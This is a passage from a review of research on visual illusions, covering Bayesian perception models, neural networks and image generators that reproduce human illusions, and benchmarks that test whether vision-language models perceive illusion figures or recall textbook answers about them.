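The first two steps, which the grey surfaces illustrate, are mathematical, but the third is a claim about people. Weiss and colleagues claim only that "many" motion illusions result from a strategy that is optimal under reasonable assumptions. Geisler and Kersten caution that evolution and learning can settle on a solution that beats similar ones without being the best. People don't always follow Bayes' rule. *The Bayesian brain* describes experiments in which people know the contents of two urns and the chance of each being used. They see a marble from one urn and judge which urn it came from, but give too little weight to the evidence from the marble. The task involves explicit probabilities rather than vision, but it shows that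 claims of near-optimal inference need evidence in each case.

Even if the third step is right, the conclusion covers only the illusions that a correct model predicts. White's illusion may have another cause.

### Illusions that point away from the prior

In the examples so far, the prior moves the estimate towards what is common. In some other illusions, the estimate moves away from what is common. Vertical and horizontal edges are the most common in natural scenes, but people see a line tilted slightly from vertical as more tilted than it is. Larger objects tend to be heavier, but when two objects weigh the same, people judge the smaller one to be heavier.

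Wei and Stocker (2015) argue in *A Bayesian observer model constrained by efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts* that such errors can still come from Bayesian inference. Their explanation depends on efficient coding, the hypothesis that the nervous system represents common values more precisely than rare ones because its capacity is limited.

Efficient coding can push the best estimate of a line's tilt away from vertical, even though vertical edges are more common than tilted ones. It divides the range of tilts into steps that each contain the same share of natural edges, so the steps are narrow near vertical and wider further away. Suppose the signal indicates a tilt of 10 degrees from vertical, but noise in the nervous system may have shifted it by one step either way. If one step covers 1 degree towards vertical and 2 degrees away from it, the true tilt is equally likely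 to be 9 or 12 degrees. The best estimate is the average of the two, 10.5 degrees.

Wei and Stocker, in *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood*, derive the general result. For a value θ with prior density p(θ), and small noise, the bias is approximately

b(θ) ≈ C × d/dθ [1 / p(θ)²]

where C is a positive constant that depends on the noise. As p falls, 1/p² rises, so the bias points towards rarer values. A more general formula in *The Bayesian brain* separates the two influences. Applied to this case, with squared error as the measure, it shows that the uneven precision pushes the estimate away from the common value exactly twice as hard as the prior pulls it back.

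This account makes predictions that the simpler one doesn't. If efficient coding is right, about 1.5 times as many cells in the visual cortex should respond best to vertical and horizontal edges as to diagonal ones, which is close to the measured ratio in monkeys and cats. Noise inside the nervous system should also increase the error away from vertical, while noise added to the picture should reduce it. Wei and Stocker report that existing measurements of perceived orientation and of the perceived fineness of stripes agree with these predictions. *The size-weight illusion and beyond* applies the same formula to weight, with a prior that favours equal density.

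Illusions that point away from the prior are compatible with the thesis, but its second step needs revising. A good estimator can err towards common values or away from them, depending on how its limited precision is distributed.

### Priors chosen after the fact

That flexibility makes another objection more serious: a theorist who can choose any prior and any pattern of noise can find a combination that makes almost any illusion optimal. Wei and Stocker reject this as a criticism of the whole approach, but they concede that researchers have often chosen the prior and the noise for mathematical convenience. They instead based the prior on the distribution of edge orientations found in studies of natural images, and derived the shape of the likelihood from efficient coding.

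The slow-motion prior in Weiss and colleagues' model did not have this support. They suggested that someone could estimate it from the statistics of motion in the world. Until someone does, the strongest argument for the model is that one assumption explains many illusions that nobody had thought were related.

Some results would also count against optimal inference whatever the prior. *Repulsion from the Prior* (2017) proves two limits on an estimator that minimizes average squared error. Its estimates cannot vary more than the true values do, and its average estimate cannot be too high at every true value. The grey-surface estimator obeys the first limit, since its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the surfaces. If an experiment found that an observer violated either limit in an environment whose statistics the observer had learned, the result would be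 hard to reconcile with optimal inference.

Newer experiments don't always fit either version of the theory. *Motion direction biases around the clock* tested people with one direction of motion more common than the others. Their errors weren't simply biased toward or away from that direction, and when unsure they often reported horizontal motion. A second, built-in preference for horizontal motion could account for this, but the theory's critics object to adding preferences to fit new results.

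### Wiring

Illusions might also be side effects of how nerve cells connect. Many cells in the eye respond more when light falls on the centre of a small region and less when it falls on the surrounding ring. These cells exaggerate local contrast, which could make a grey square look lighter on black than on white even if the brain infers nothing about shadows.

*Empirical evaluation of computational models of lightness perception* (Nedimović, Zdravković and Domijan, 2022) gives this objection some weight. It tested eight models on 13 displays and compared their predictions with the judgements of 85 people. The best model, a descendant of ODOG that only filters the image and adjusts the strength of the filter responses, predicted the judgements for every display except one. Murray's probabilistic model succeeded mainly on simple contrast figures, though the test didn't include the argyle figure,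 which it handles well. Most of the models also did poorly on collages of many greys, which are closer to ordinary scenes, so success on illusions doesn't show that a model can judge surfaces in general.

Explanations based on wiring and on experience are compatible, because experience could have shaped the wiring. In *Properties of artificial neurons that report lightness* (2014), Morgenstern, Rukmini and colleagues simulated the evolution of small networks with 37 light sensors each. They selected the networks whose output best matched the brightness rank of a central spot among spots with similar surroundings in natural images. After 2,000 generations, the best networks had developed an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, while networks that evolved with random patterns had not.

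This supports only part of the thesis. Morgenstern and colleagues think that lightness reflects how often a pattern of light has occurred in the past, and that this evolved because it led to successful behaviour. They don't think vision estimates reflectance at all. Both sides agree that lightness illusions come from experience with images, but they disagree about whether the visual system uses that experience to infer the scene.

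### Better sensors and other histories

If illusions come from noise and priors, a machine with less noise or different experience should have different illusions than people do. The thesis therefore doesn't imply that machines must see as people do, and finding different illusions in machines would be consistent with it.

Suppose the grey-surface system averages 16 independent readings of a surface before applying the prior. The noise falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and the weight on the reading rises from 0.36 to 0.9. For the surface of reflectance 0.95, the bias shrinks from 0.29 to 0.045. Applying the prior to each reading and then averaging the 16 estimates would leave the bias at 0.29. In UT Austin's *Scientists Develop New Theory to Understand Why Our Perception is Biased*, Wei likewise says the best way to reduce bias is to gather more data before deciding. However, 16 sharp photographs of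 the oval plate from the same position would not help the kitchen robot.

A system that learned from different surroundings can make the opposite error. Suppose a second system has the same sensor but learned and works among darker surfaces, with a mean reflectance of 0.3 and the same spread. For a surface of reflectance 0.4, the first system's average estimate is 0.46, which is too light, and the second system's is 0.34, which is too dark. Each system still has the lowest possible average error for its own surroundings.

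The estimator with the lowest average squared error must be biased for at least some surfaces whenever some uncertainty remains. The proof is short. If an estimator were right on average for every surface, its estimates would vary as much as the surfaces do, plus any variation added by noise. But *Repulsion from the Prior* shows that, under uncertainty, the best estimates must vary less than the surfaces. A designer who can't accept this bias can use the raw readings, which are unbiased but have a typical error of 0.20 instead of 0.12.

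A good estimator need not share human illusions. The two grey-surface systems have different illusions from each other, so they can't both share ours. Networks trained on images can show human-like illusions, depending on their data, noise and task. In the model of Weiss and colleagues, halving the noise has the same effect as doubling the contrast, so a machine with a less noisy sensor could correctly report the motion of a faint, narrow rhombus that people see moving diagonally. A motorway camera might learn a prior centred on 100 kilometres an hour instead of zero. In fog it would overestimate the speed of a slow lorry, whereas people would underestimate it.

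## Illusions in networks trained on images

Researchers have to test networks for human illusions one figure at a time, and they can't ask most networks what a figure looks like. If a network outputs a relevant quantity, such as reflectance, researchers can use that. If it outputs an image, they can compare the pixels in two places. Otherwise they have to measure the activity of the network's internal units. These measures can give different results for the same network, so a study's conclusion can depend on which one it uses.

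### Corney and Lotto's networks

Corney and Lotto trained 50 of their small networks on computer-made "dead leaves" scenes of overlapping discs in random greys. A few discs were large and many were small, which gave the scenes some of the statistics of natural images. A second pattern of larger, heavily blurred discs supplied the light. The program multiplied the two patterns pixel by pixel and gave the network only the product. In a fifth of the scenes, it also laid separately lit strips across the front, as if the viewer were looking through branches. The network had to estimate the reflectance of the central patch, which could be in either layer.

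The root-mean-square error was 0.171 on 10,000 new scenes. It rose to 0.20 when the patch had a plain background under even light, which offers fewer clues about the lighting.

Corney and Lotto tested the networks on figures that had not appeared in training. The networks overestimated a patch of intensity 0.5 by 0.36 on average when it lay on black, and underestimated it by 0.17 when it lay on white. People err in the same directions, which is called brightness contrast, and dark surroundings also affect them more strongly. The networks also showed White's illusion, in which stripes change the apparent brightness of grey patches in the opposite direction to brightness contrast. Few models at the time produced both effects without being adjusted to fit. As in people, White's illusion weakened when the stripes were wider or the grey patches taller.

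A separate group of networks, trained without the strips in front, still showed brightness contrast but not White's illusion. Corney and Lotto argue that the first group had learned to ignore surfaces outside the patch's own layer, because the two layers were lit independently and those surfaces carried no information about the light on the patch. Only the training scenes differed, so this is the paper's best evidence that experience causes a particular illusion, but the paper mentions it only as unpublished data.

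The illusions also tended to grow as training reduced the error, and Corney and Lotto concluded that they are causally related to solving the task. This is plausible, because a network with random weights makes no sensible use of the surroundings and must learn to treat them as a clue to the light in order to estimate reflectance. Misleading surroundings will then cause errors. But the result covers only the improvement from random weights to an error of 0.171, and we can't tell from it what would happen to the illusions if the error fell much further. Networks with up to 50 middle units were not significantly more accurate, so there was no much better network to compare.

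In an ideal system, part of the illusion would probably disappear. In these scenes neither light nor reflectance can exceed 1, so a patch of intensity 0.5 must have a reflectance of at least 0.5. Yet the networks' average estimate on a white background was 0.33, which would require light of strength 1.5. No correct prior would lead to that estimate, so this half of the illusion is a fault in what the networks learned. Their average estimate on a black background, 0.86, is possible. A black background gives almost no information about the light, so the best estimate lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1. If the true reflectance is 0.5, even an ideal system will overestimate it.

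Corney and Lotto went further and argued that all visual animals must experience human illusions, whatever their neural machinery. The fifty networks are weak evidence for this claim because they all had the same design and were trained on the same task and the same kind of scene.

### Networks that clean up photographs

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions* (2018), Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on real photographs to remove noise, blur or the colour cast of the lighting, tasks with no obvious connection to illusions. These networks output a picture, so the researchers fed in figures containing two identical targets and checked whether one came out lighter than the other.

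The tests used five classic figures in grey. The denoising and deblurring networks each shifted the targets' shade in the same direction as human vision in four of the figures, and the colour-correcting network did so in three. The deblurring and colour-correcting networks reversed the Dungeon illusion, in which people see a grey square as closer in shade to its surroundings than it is.

The results depended on details that have little to do with the photographs. Doubling the width of the Dungeon targets from 4 pixels to 8 removed the effect in the denoising network. In a deeper version, adding connections that skip layers removed the Dungeon effect and a contrast effect in grey figures, although one arrangement of these connections kept the Dungeon effect for the finest pattern. Because networks trained on the same photographs had different illusions, the statistics of natural images can't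 be the whole explanation.

*Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), a follow-up by the same group, compared simple networks with a 17-layer denoiser that other researchers had built for practical use. The simple networks shifted the targets in the same direction as human vision about 80% of the time, but the 17-layer network hardly shifted them at all. In a coloured Dungeon figure, for example, both targets had a green value of 1. The simplest denoiser returned 0.38 for one and 0.76 for the other, while the 17-layer network returned 0.98 for both.

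We should expect this from a good denoiser, which is meant to return the original pixel values. Two equal targets in a clean figure should stay equal, so any illusion is a mistake. Estimating the paint on a surface is a different task, so the 17-layer network's result doesn't refute Corney and Lotto on lightness. It does count against the suggestion by Gomez-Villa and colleagues that such illusions appear in any system that performs basic visual tasks in natural environments.

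The follow-up also borrowed a method from experiments on people, in which someone looks at a coloured patch on a coloured background, then picks the colour that looks the same on a neutral background. For a network, a program searches for the colour that produces the same response on the neutral background. This avoids assuming that the output picture is what the network "sees". People's matches move away from the background colour, but those of the simple networks moved towards it. In the networks with four middle layers, the shifts were about as large as people's but in the opposite direction. The same networks had looked human-like when the researchers compared output pixels.

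### Rotating snakes

The rotating snakes figure is a still picture of rings made of repeating coloured segments, but most people see the rings turn. *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2018) tested the figure on PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video. Each layer of PredNet predicts its own input and passes only the prediction error upwards. This design follows predictive coding, a theory that the brain works the same way.

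The researchers trained PredNet on about five hours of video from cameras on the caps of visitors to Disney World. They then gave it 20 identical copies of the snakes picture and let it predict the next frames. The correct prediction is the same picture again, but when they used software to track points from one predicted frame to the next, the rings had turned slightly in the direction people report. A control figure with similar shapes and colours, which looks still to people, produced only small movements.

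PredNet predicted the motion of a real propeller after about 40,000 training frames, but the illusion appeared only after about 400,000. This resembles the growth of illusions in Corney and Lotto's networks, but the evidence for PredNet is weaker. Between 100,000 and 300,000 frames, the software detected a drift across much of the picture that the researchers couldn't explain. The data page for the trained network, *Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding Deep Neural Network*, reports a bug that made the training video play the same two frames in a row, and supplies a model trained on a corrected version. The effect varies between trained copies of PredNet and doesn't consistently match people's judgements.

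*Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test of such networks on 1,500 pictures. The motion the networks predicted separated a group of motion illusions from other images.

Even a reliable effect would not show that prediction causes the illusion in people. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, reproduced the illusion with an array of standard motion detectors whose responses level off for strong signals. Their model has no adjustable parameters, and it also predicts the weak reversed motion that people see at certain shades of grey. According to *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, which tested ten models of motion estimation, no single explanation is generally accepted.

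### Contours that are not there

The Kanizsa square consists of four discs, each missing a quarter, with the cut-outs facing inwards. People see a square whose edges cross blank paper and whose interior looks slightly brighter than the background.

In 2018, Baker and colleagues tested AlexNet, an image classifier with no feedback from later layers to earlier ones, on a related figure. They retrained its last step to tell fat rectangles from thin ones, and it could then also do so when the rectangles were suggested only by cut-out discs. To find out how, they added random noise to the pictures and worked out which pixels influenced the answer. Pixels along the illusory edges influence people's answers, but they found no sign of this in AlexNet and concluded that such networks do not perceive illusory contours.

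Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, consider that conclusion too strong, because an illusory contour might exist in a network's internal activity without appearing in a map of pixels. They studied closure, the tendency to join fragments into a whole shape, one of the grouping rules Gestalt psychologists described in the early twentieth century. They gave Inception, a classifier trained on photographs, three kinds of picture: a complete triangle, its three corners alone, and the same corners turned out of line. They then compared the activity these produced near the end of the network. The aligned corners produced activity more like the complete triangle's than the disordered corners did, and the difference increased with the length of the fragments.

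Training on natural images was important for closure. The same network showed no closure when Kim and colleagues trained it on random noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels. It showed weak closure when they trained it on photographs with shuffled labels. It also showed weak closure without any training, which must come from its architecture.

Pang, O'May and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*, object that the similarity might come from corners pointing the right way, whether or not the network represents anything between them. They trained a small network with feedback connections, first to reconstruct natural photographs and then to tell real squares from cut-out discs facing in random directions. The training did not include the Kanizsa arrangement, so the network's answer would show whether it treated the figure more like a square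 or separate discs.

After 100 rounds of feedback, the network gave the Kanizsa figure a 48% probability of being a square. It gave 20% to a control figure in which all the discs faced outwards. Three comparison networks without feedback gave both figures less than 1%, although they identified real squares almost perfectly.

The network could also reconstruct its input as a picture, so Pang and colleagues measured whether the inside of the illusory square came out brighter than the outside (or darker, for light discs on a dark background). The difference was consistent but small, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for a real square. It was still 5 to 10 times larger than for the control figures, and it disappeared when they switched off the feedback. When they trained the network on simple shapes without the photographs, it treated inward and outward discs alike.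 Feedback and natural images both seem necessary for the illusion in this network, though the 20% for the control figure suggests that feedback also made the network more likely to report squares in general.

Closure is only one form of grouping. Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, tested 16 networks using a method from psychology. The method starts with two pictures that differ only in the position of a dot, and adds an identical second dot to both. The new dot carries no information by itself, yet people tell the pictures apart faster, because they see pairs of dots with different spacing or tilt. Biscione and Bowers measured whether the extra dot also made a network's internal activity differ more between the two pictures. It did in convolutional networks, but only at the output layer. With more complex shapes, most networks matched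 people on only a few sets of shapes. Psychologists generally think that grouping comes before recognition and makes it easier, so an effect confined to the last layer probably has a different cause.

Another illusory contour appears where two sets of parallel lines meet but are offset. People see an edge along the line ends, although none is drawn. *Abutting Grating Illusion* (2022) used this effect to test neural networks. The networks are trained on ordinary handwritten digits, then tested on digits that are visible only through such edges. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception*, report that most of 109 models tested this way did little better than chance.

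One network designed specifically to read the altered digits better has feedback connections modelled on the visual cortex, filters at several scales, and an additional training task of finding edges. It read the digits considerably more accurately than other current models. This shows that a network can acquire the ability, but its designers had to aim for it.

### Image generators

Diffusion models, which generate many of today's synthetic images, learn to remove noise from pictures step by step, which lets them produce a picture from noise alone. The process can also run backwards, gradually turning a picture into something like noise. In *The Art of Deception*, Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran it backwards on illusions, stopped after 5 or 10 steps, and converted the result back into a picture. Targets that were identical in the original often differed in the result, in the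 direction people see.

One of their tests used about 22,000 grey figures with regions that people see as darker than they are. By the loosest criterion, the model matched people on every figure after 10 diffusion steps. This means little, because converting the picture into the model's internal format and back, without any diffusion, scored 73%. The strictest criterion is more informative because conversion alone scored zero, while the model scored 44% after 5 steps and 84% after 10. The result therefore depends on when the researchers stop the diffusion, and nothing in the model determines which step corresponds to perception.

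Their next experiment was more convincing because it tested predictions about new pictures. They used a diffusion model to generate 40 pictures in which two identical targets should look different, and 40 controls. Fifteen people said the targets differed in 64% of the first group and 13% of the controls.

Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, used 35 colour illusions to compare the internal activity of six image generators that work by denoising with that of three image classifiers. For each illusion, they measured the difference in activity between two regions of identical colour, then divided the average difference by its standard deviation across the pictures. The generators all exceeded 0.5, conventionally a medium effect, at their most sensitive layer, while the classifiers did not. A generator and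 a classifier with similar transformer designs scored 0.71 and 0.29, which suggests that the training task matters more than the architecture.

However, when Ranka and Chopra copied this activity into the processing of matching pictures without the illusion, the output pixels did not measurably change in four models. A test of the output alone would therefore have missed the activity. They suspect that the shifts in *The Art of Deception* arose instead because noise destroys a target's surroundings sooner than the target itself.

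Their own result also calls for caution. The sample of 35 pictures is small, and one copy of the transformer generator with random weights scored 0.74, slightly more than the trained version, although the typical untrained copy scored about half as much. A difference in internal activity can evidently arise without any training on images.

Fukiage (2026; *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*) tested expectations more directly, in 25 image and video generators. A generator's prediction error on a picture roughly indicates how improbable the picture is given what the generator has learned. Fukiage altered 140 photographs of faces by turning the eyes and mouth upside down. People find the result grotesque when the face is upright but hardly notice it when the whole face is inverted, which psychologists call the Thatcher effect. The alteration also raised the generators'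 errors much more for upright faces than for inverted ones. Across individual pictures, the increase in the best model's error correlated at 0.84 with the drop in people's naturalness ratings.

For computer-made scenes with inconsistent shadows, reflections or lighting, the highest correlation was 0.64. People tolerate many such inconsistencies, and the generators were often insensitive to the same ones. However, people noticed reflections of slightly the wrong colour, which the models largely failed to detect. Fukiage had to compare matched pairs, because a single picture's error depends heavily on its complexity. Deleting a shadow, for example, can lower the error even though the scene becomes physically wrong.

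These generators were trained on pictures in which faces are usually upright, as they are in human experience, and nobody designed them to share people's blind spots. The result supports the Bayesian account's assumption that similar experience produces similar expectations. It doesn't show that the generators have illusions, because the experiment didn't require them to estimate anything about a scene.

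### Competence and illusions

Human-like illusions are not a general by-product of being good at a visual task. If they were, networks that are better at a task should have stronger illusions. Corney and Lotto's networks and PredNet fit this pattern during training, but others don't. In Inception, closure peaked after about a sixth of the training the network needed to reach its best accuracy. Pang and colleagues' networks without feedback recognized nearly every real square but no illusory ones. The 17-layer denoiser was better at its task than the simple networks but had weaker illusions.

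A network without an illusion is not necessarily better. Brightness contrast appears in many ordinary networks, and an engineer who needs accurate pixel values would want to remove it. But the absence of illusory contours may be a sign that a network lacks a useful skill. The 109 models that mostly failed on abutting gratings avoided the illusion, but they also failed to read digits that people can read. Real objects often match the background along part of their edge, and a system that can fill in the missing part should find them more easily.

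The literature lacks a much more accurate network trained on Corney and Lotto's original task. If such a network still overestimated the patch on black but estimated the patch on white correctly, this would distinguish the illusion that any good estimator would have because of ambiguity from the one that came from imperfect learning.

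## Illusions in vision-language models: seeing or remembering

Unlike a network trained only on images, a vision-language model (VLM) can repeat a textbook explanation of an illusion, because its training data include the famous figures along with their explanations. The Müller-Lyer figure, for example, consists of two equal lines with arrowheads at both ends. The arrowheads point outwards on one line and inwards on the other, and people see the line with inward-pointing heads as longer. Most web pages about the figure explain that one line looks longer although the two are equal. A VLM that gives either answer may have got it from the picture or from such a page, so a correct answer is no better evidence of seeing than a human-like error.

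### Separating the picture from the memory

The simplest precaution is to use a picture that has never been online. Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?* describes how Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, put a blue filter over a photograph of sashimi and showed it to GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI. The fish still looks pink to people, and GPT-4V gave the same answer. Papailiopoulos stressed that this was not a scientific study. The model can't have memorized an answer about an unpublished picture, but it could have learned elsewhere that sashimi is pink.

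A new drawing of a famous figure has a similar weakness, because a model can recognize the type. Researchers therefore change the figure so that a memorized answer no longer fits. Swapping the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer figure makes the other line look longer, so a model that always answers "top" will match people on only one of the two versions. Researchers can also remove the arrowheads, which are the inducers (the parts that cause the illusion). People then see equal lines, so a model that still reports an illusion must be responding to something other than the inducers.

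Another control is to make one line actually longer, so that the textbook answer "equal" is wrong. A model might also fail this test because the difference is too small for it to detect, so the test is informative only if the model can detect the same difference without the arrowheads.

### Illusions where there are none

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) gave each of ten well-known illusions a counterpart in which everything is as it seems, such as Müller-Lyer lines of very different lengths, or an ordinary duck in place of the duck-rabbit. Three leading VLMs of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, treated most of these counterparts as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they did so for all or nearly all of them.

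The three models even reported illusions in some plain pictures that Ullman included only to check that they could answer the questions. Ullman grants that a person who knows the checker-shadow figure might glance at an altered copy and say that the squares match, but a closer look would correct the mistake. Ullman takes these failures to suggest that the models' human-like answers on the original illusions also come from matching pictures to similar ones in the training data.

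### VI-Probe

Ten figures are a small sample, but a much larger study found a similar failure in later models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, built VI-Probe, a program that draws 27 classic illusions of size, colour and orientation. It also draws altered versions of each figure that reverse the correct answer, for example by making two equal circles differ in size. It then draws the original and altered figures again without the inducers, as matched controls.

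The study tested 15 VLMs and counted an answer as correct only if the model also answered the opposite question correctly. For example, a model that said two circles were the same size also had to deny that they were different. This guards against crediting a model that simply prefers one word. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave the same reply to both questions in 47% of cases.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | Illusion multiplier |
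|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

GPT-5, Opus and Haiku each average 48% over the original and altered illusions, although they behave very differently. A program that always answered "equal" would average about 50%. The controls are more informative than these averages. GPT-5 failed on 48% of the altered figures without inducers and 96% of those with them, so the inducers probably account for about half of its failures on the latter.

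In another test, Sun and colleagues removed the two lines from the Müller-Lyer figure and left only the arrowheads. GPT-5 still answered every time that the lines were equally long. This is a hallucination, since there were no lines to compare. However, the required answer format allowed only yes or no, so GPT-5 had no proper way to report that the lines were missing.

The illusion multiplier in the last column compares two drops in accuracy:

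multiplier = (drop from original to altered illusions) / (drop from original to altered controls)

Both drops are taken as positive numbers. For GPT-5, they are 87.27 and 44.31 points, which gives a multiplier of 1.97. Sun and colleagues interpret a multiplier well above 1 as a sign that memory overrides the image, one near 1 as a sign that the two compete, and one well below 1 as a sign of weak vision. They therefore find different causes in different model families. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.30) seem to rely on memory, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 (both 1.01) fall in between, and all the Qwen models are below 1.

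They also varied the strength of the alteration. GPT-5 scored between 0% and 5% on the altered illusions at every strength, including those at which people notice the change about 95% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1's score varied with the strength, so the image influenced its answers at least somewhat.

The evidence for separate causes is weaker than the evidence that something goes wrong, because a low multiplier can arise in several ways. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's is low because the model already failed on most of the original illusions and had little accuracy left to lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 also has a low multiplier, since it did about equally well on original and altered illusions, but it did better than Opus on the controls on average, so its vision can't be especially weak. It is also puzzling that GPT-5's accuracy on the altered controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the alteration grew stronger,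 since a larger difference should be easier to detect.

Some of the scores may have another explanation. When Sun and colleagues told the models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only what was visible, GPT-5's score on altered size illusions rose from 2% to 66%, but its score on the originals fell from 98% to 14%. They describe this as an all-or-nothing switch from memory to visual analysis. Yet GPT-5 still recognized every pair of equal targets when there were no inducers. Like people, it misjudged them only when inducers were present, so its memorized answers may have been hiding an illusion. VI-Probe can't settle this, because models only had to say whether two circles were equal, not which one looked larger.

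### Asking for the fact and asking for the appearance

Watanabe (2026) asked both kinds of question in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*. The study used 300 new drawings of 25 illusions, in normal and reversed versions and with the inducers removed. It tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without extended reasoning ("thinking").

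The ladder consists of eight versions of the question, which Watanabe put to each model. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the neutral version asks which line looks longer, and another asks which line is actually longer. Other versions warn the model not to be fooled, say that the figure is an illusion, or give the kind of illusion or its name. One states that the lines are equal but still asks which looks longer, and one makes a false statement about which line is longer. With three wordings of each version and 16 repetitions, the study collected 460,800 answers.

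When asked for the physical fact, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. When asked about appearance, it usually gave the illusory answer, and still did in 87% to 89% of cases after being told the truth. Naming the illusion made no difference either. Only the warning reduced illusory answers to questions about appearance. Both kinds of answer can be right for the question asked, but which one users want by default is a separate question.

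A high share of illusory answers could be misleading, because a question like "Even so, which line looks longer?" invites the model to pick a line. Watanabe therefore used a direction measure that leaves out the answers "same":

D = (answers naming the illusion's side) / (all answers naming a side)

Suppose a model gives 200 answers, of which 60 are "same", 119 name the line that people see as longer, and 21 name the other. D is then 119/140, or 0.85. A model that always answers "top" gets 0.5, because the illusion makes the top line look longer in one version and the bottom line look longer in the reversed one.

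Sonnet with thinking had a D of 0.81 for the neutral question and 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.96) after being told the truth. Haiku without thinking stayed close to 0.5. D applies to the 13 illusions with two sides. For the other 12, such as figures that seem to move, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusory answers on the controls from the share on the illusions.

By these measures, the drawing itself influenced Sonnet's answers for 16 of the 25 illusions when thinking was on and the model had been told the truth. The count was 13 for Sonnet without thinking, 14 for Haiku with thinking, and 6 for Haiku without it. The Müller-Lyer and checker-shadow figures were among those that influenced answers in every setting except Haiku without thinking.

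Five figures failed the test in an instructive way, because the models gave the illusory answer even when the drawing contained no illusion:

- The Fraser spiral is a set of separate circles that people see as a spiral. The models called it a spiral even without the twisted pattern that causes the effect.
- The Kanizsa triangle works like the Kanizsa square. The models reported a triangle at least 90% of the time even when the cut-out discs faced outwards.
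- The Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern seem to move. The models said that they moved or shimmered even without the features responsible.
- The rotating snakes were said to turn even in a version that looks still to people. Haiku also named the same direction whichever way the figure should appear to turn, although Sonnet with thinking nearly always chose the direction people see.

The models evidently based their answers on the overall shape of these figures. In a preliminary check, summaries of their reasoning included the illusion's name and its typical answer before they replied. A study without such controls would have counted these answers as human-like illusions.

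Sonnet's responses to false statements are further evidence that the drawing matters for the other figures. When falsely told that one side of a plain control was larger, Sonnet usually named that side. On the illusions, it usually contradicted the statement and named the side that people see as larger.

Memory could still explain these results. A model that has learned the rule "the line with inward-pointing heads looks longer" can apply it to a new or reversed drawing and get a D of 1. Watanabe accepts that the models may have learned how people describe such figures, and that the data can't distinguish this from a perceptual effect. The study also tested only two models from one company, restricted answers to one word, and took the human judgements from earlier literature instead of showing people the same drawings.

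Sonnet detected real differences of 10% almost perfectly, but only in drawings without inducers. So we can't infer that it would notice two unequal lines in a Müller-Lyer figure, where GPT-5 failed.

### A figure that few people have described

If a figure is obscure enough, a model can't have memorized much about it. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) used a picture with a short slanted line at the lower left and a column of 11 dots at the right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. The average answer from 131 people was between the fourth and fifth dots from the top, and only six people chose the right dot. None of the four VLMs asked to name the illusion could do so in 80 attempts.

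Five VLMs chose dots that were too low in all but two of 299 trials. On a scale where 0 is correct and 10 is the largest possible error, people scored 4.15 and the models scored between 4.91 and 7.78. The correct dot was at the top of the column, so any wrong answer had to be too low, as people's were. The direction of the models' errors therefore can't show that they share the human illusion. A model that ignored the line and always chose the middle dot would score 5, and three of the five models scored between 4.9 and 5.2. Watanabe and colleagues recommend that future tests put the correct dot in the middle of the column.

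Their analysis of the internal activity of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, is more informative. The model has a vision encoder, which converts the image into numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to produce an answer. A simple statistical readout of the encoder's output located the correct dot with an average error of 0.71 dots, while the model's own answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top and 5.6 when it counted from the bottom. So the encoder's output contained the information needed for a much better answer, but the language model did not use it.

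They also estimated which digit the language model favoured at each of its 64 layers. The correct digit, 1, led in the middle layers, but 5 replaced it in the later ones when the prompt asked for a visual judgement. Telling the model to ignore prior knowledge did not correct its answers, and neither did naming the illusion or adding any of 390 irrelevant introductions. A strong hint helped slightly, but the model came close to the correct answer only when the prompt gave it away.

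### Remembered facts about ordinary objects

The same problem affects pictures of everyday things. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of 91 animals, making three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and asked five leading VLMs to count the legs. The models were right 2.12% of the time, but made no mistakes on the unaltered pictures. Across seven kinds of altered picture, including logos, flags and game boards, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and about 76% of their answers were correct for the usual version of the object.

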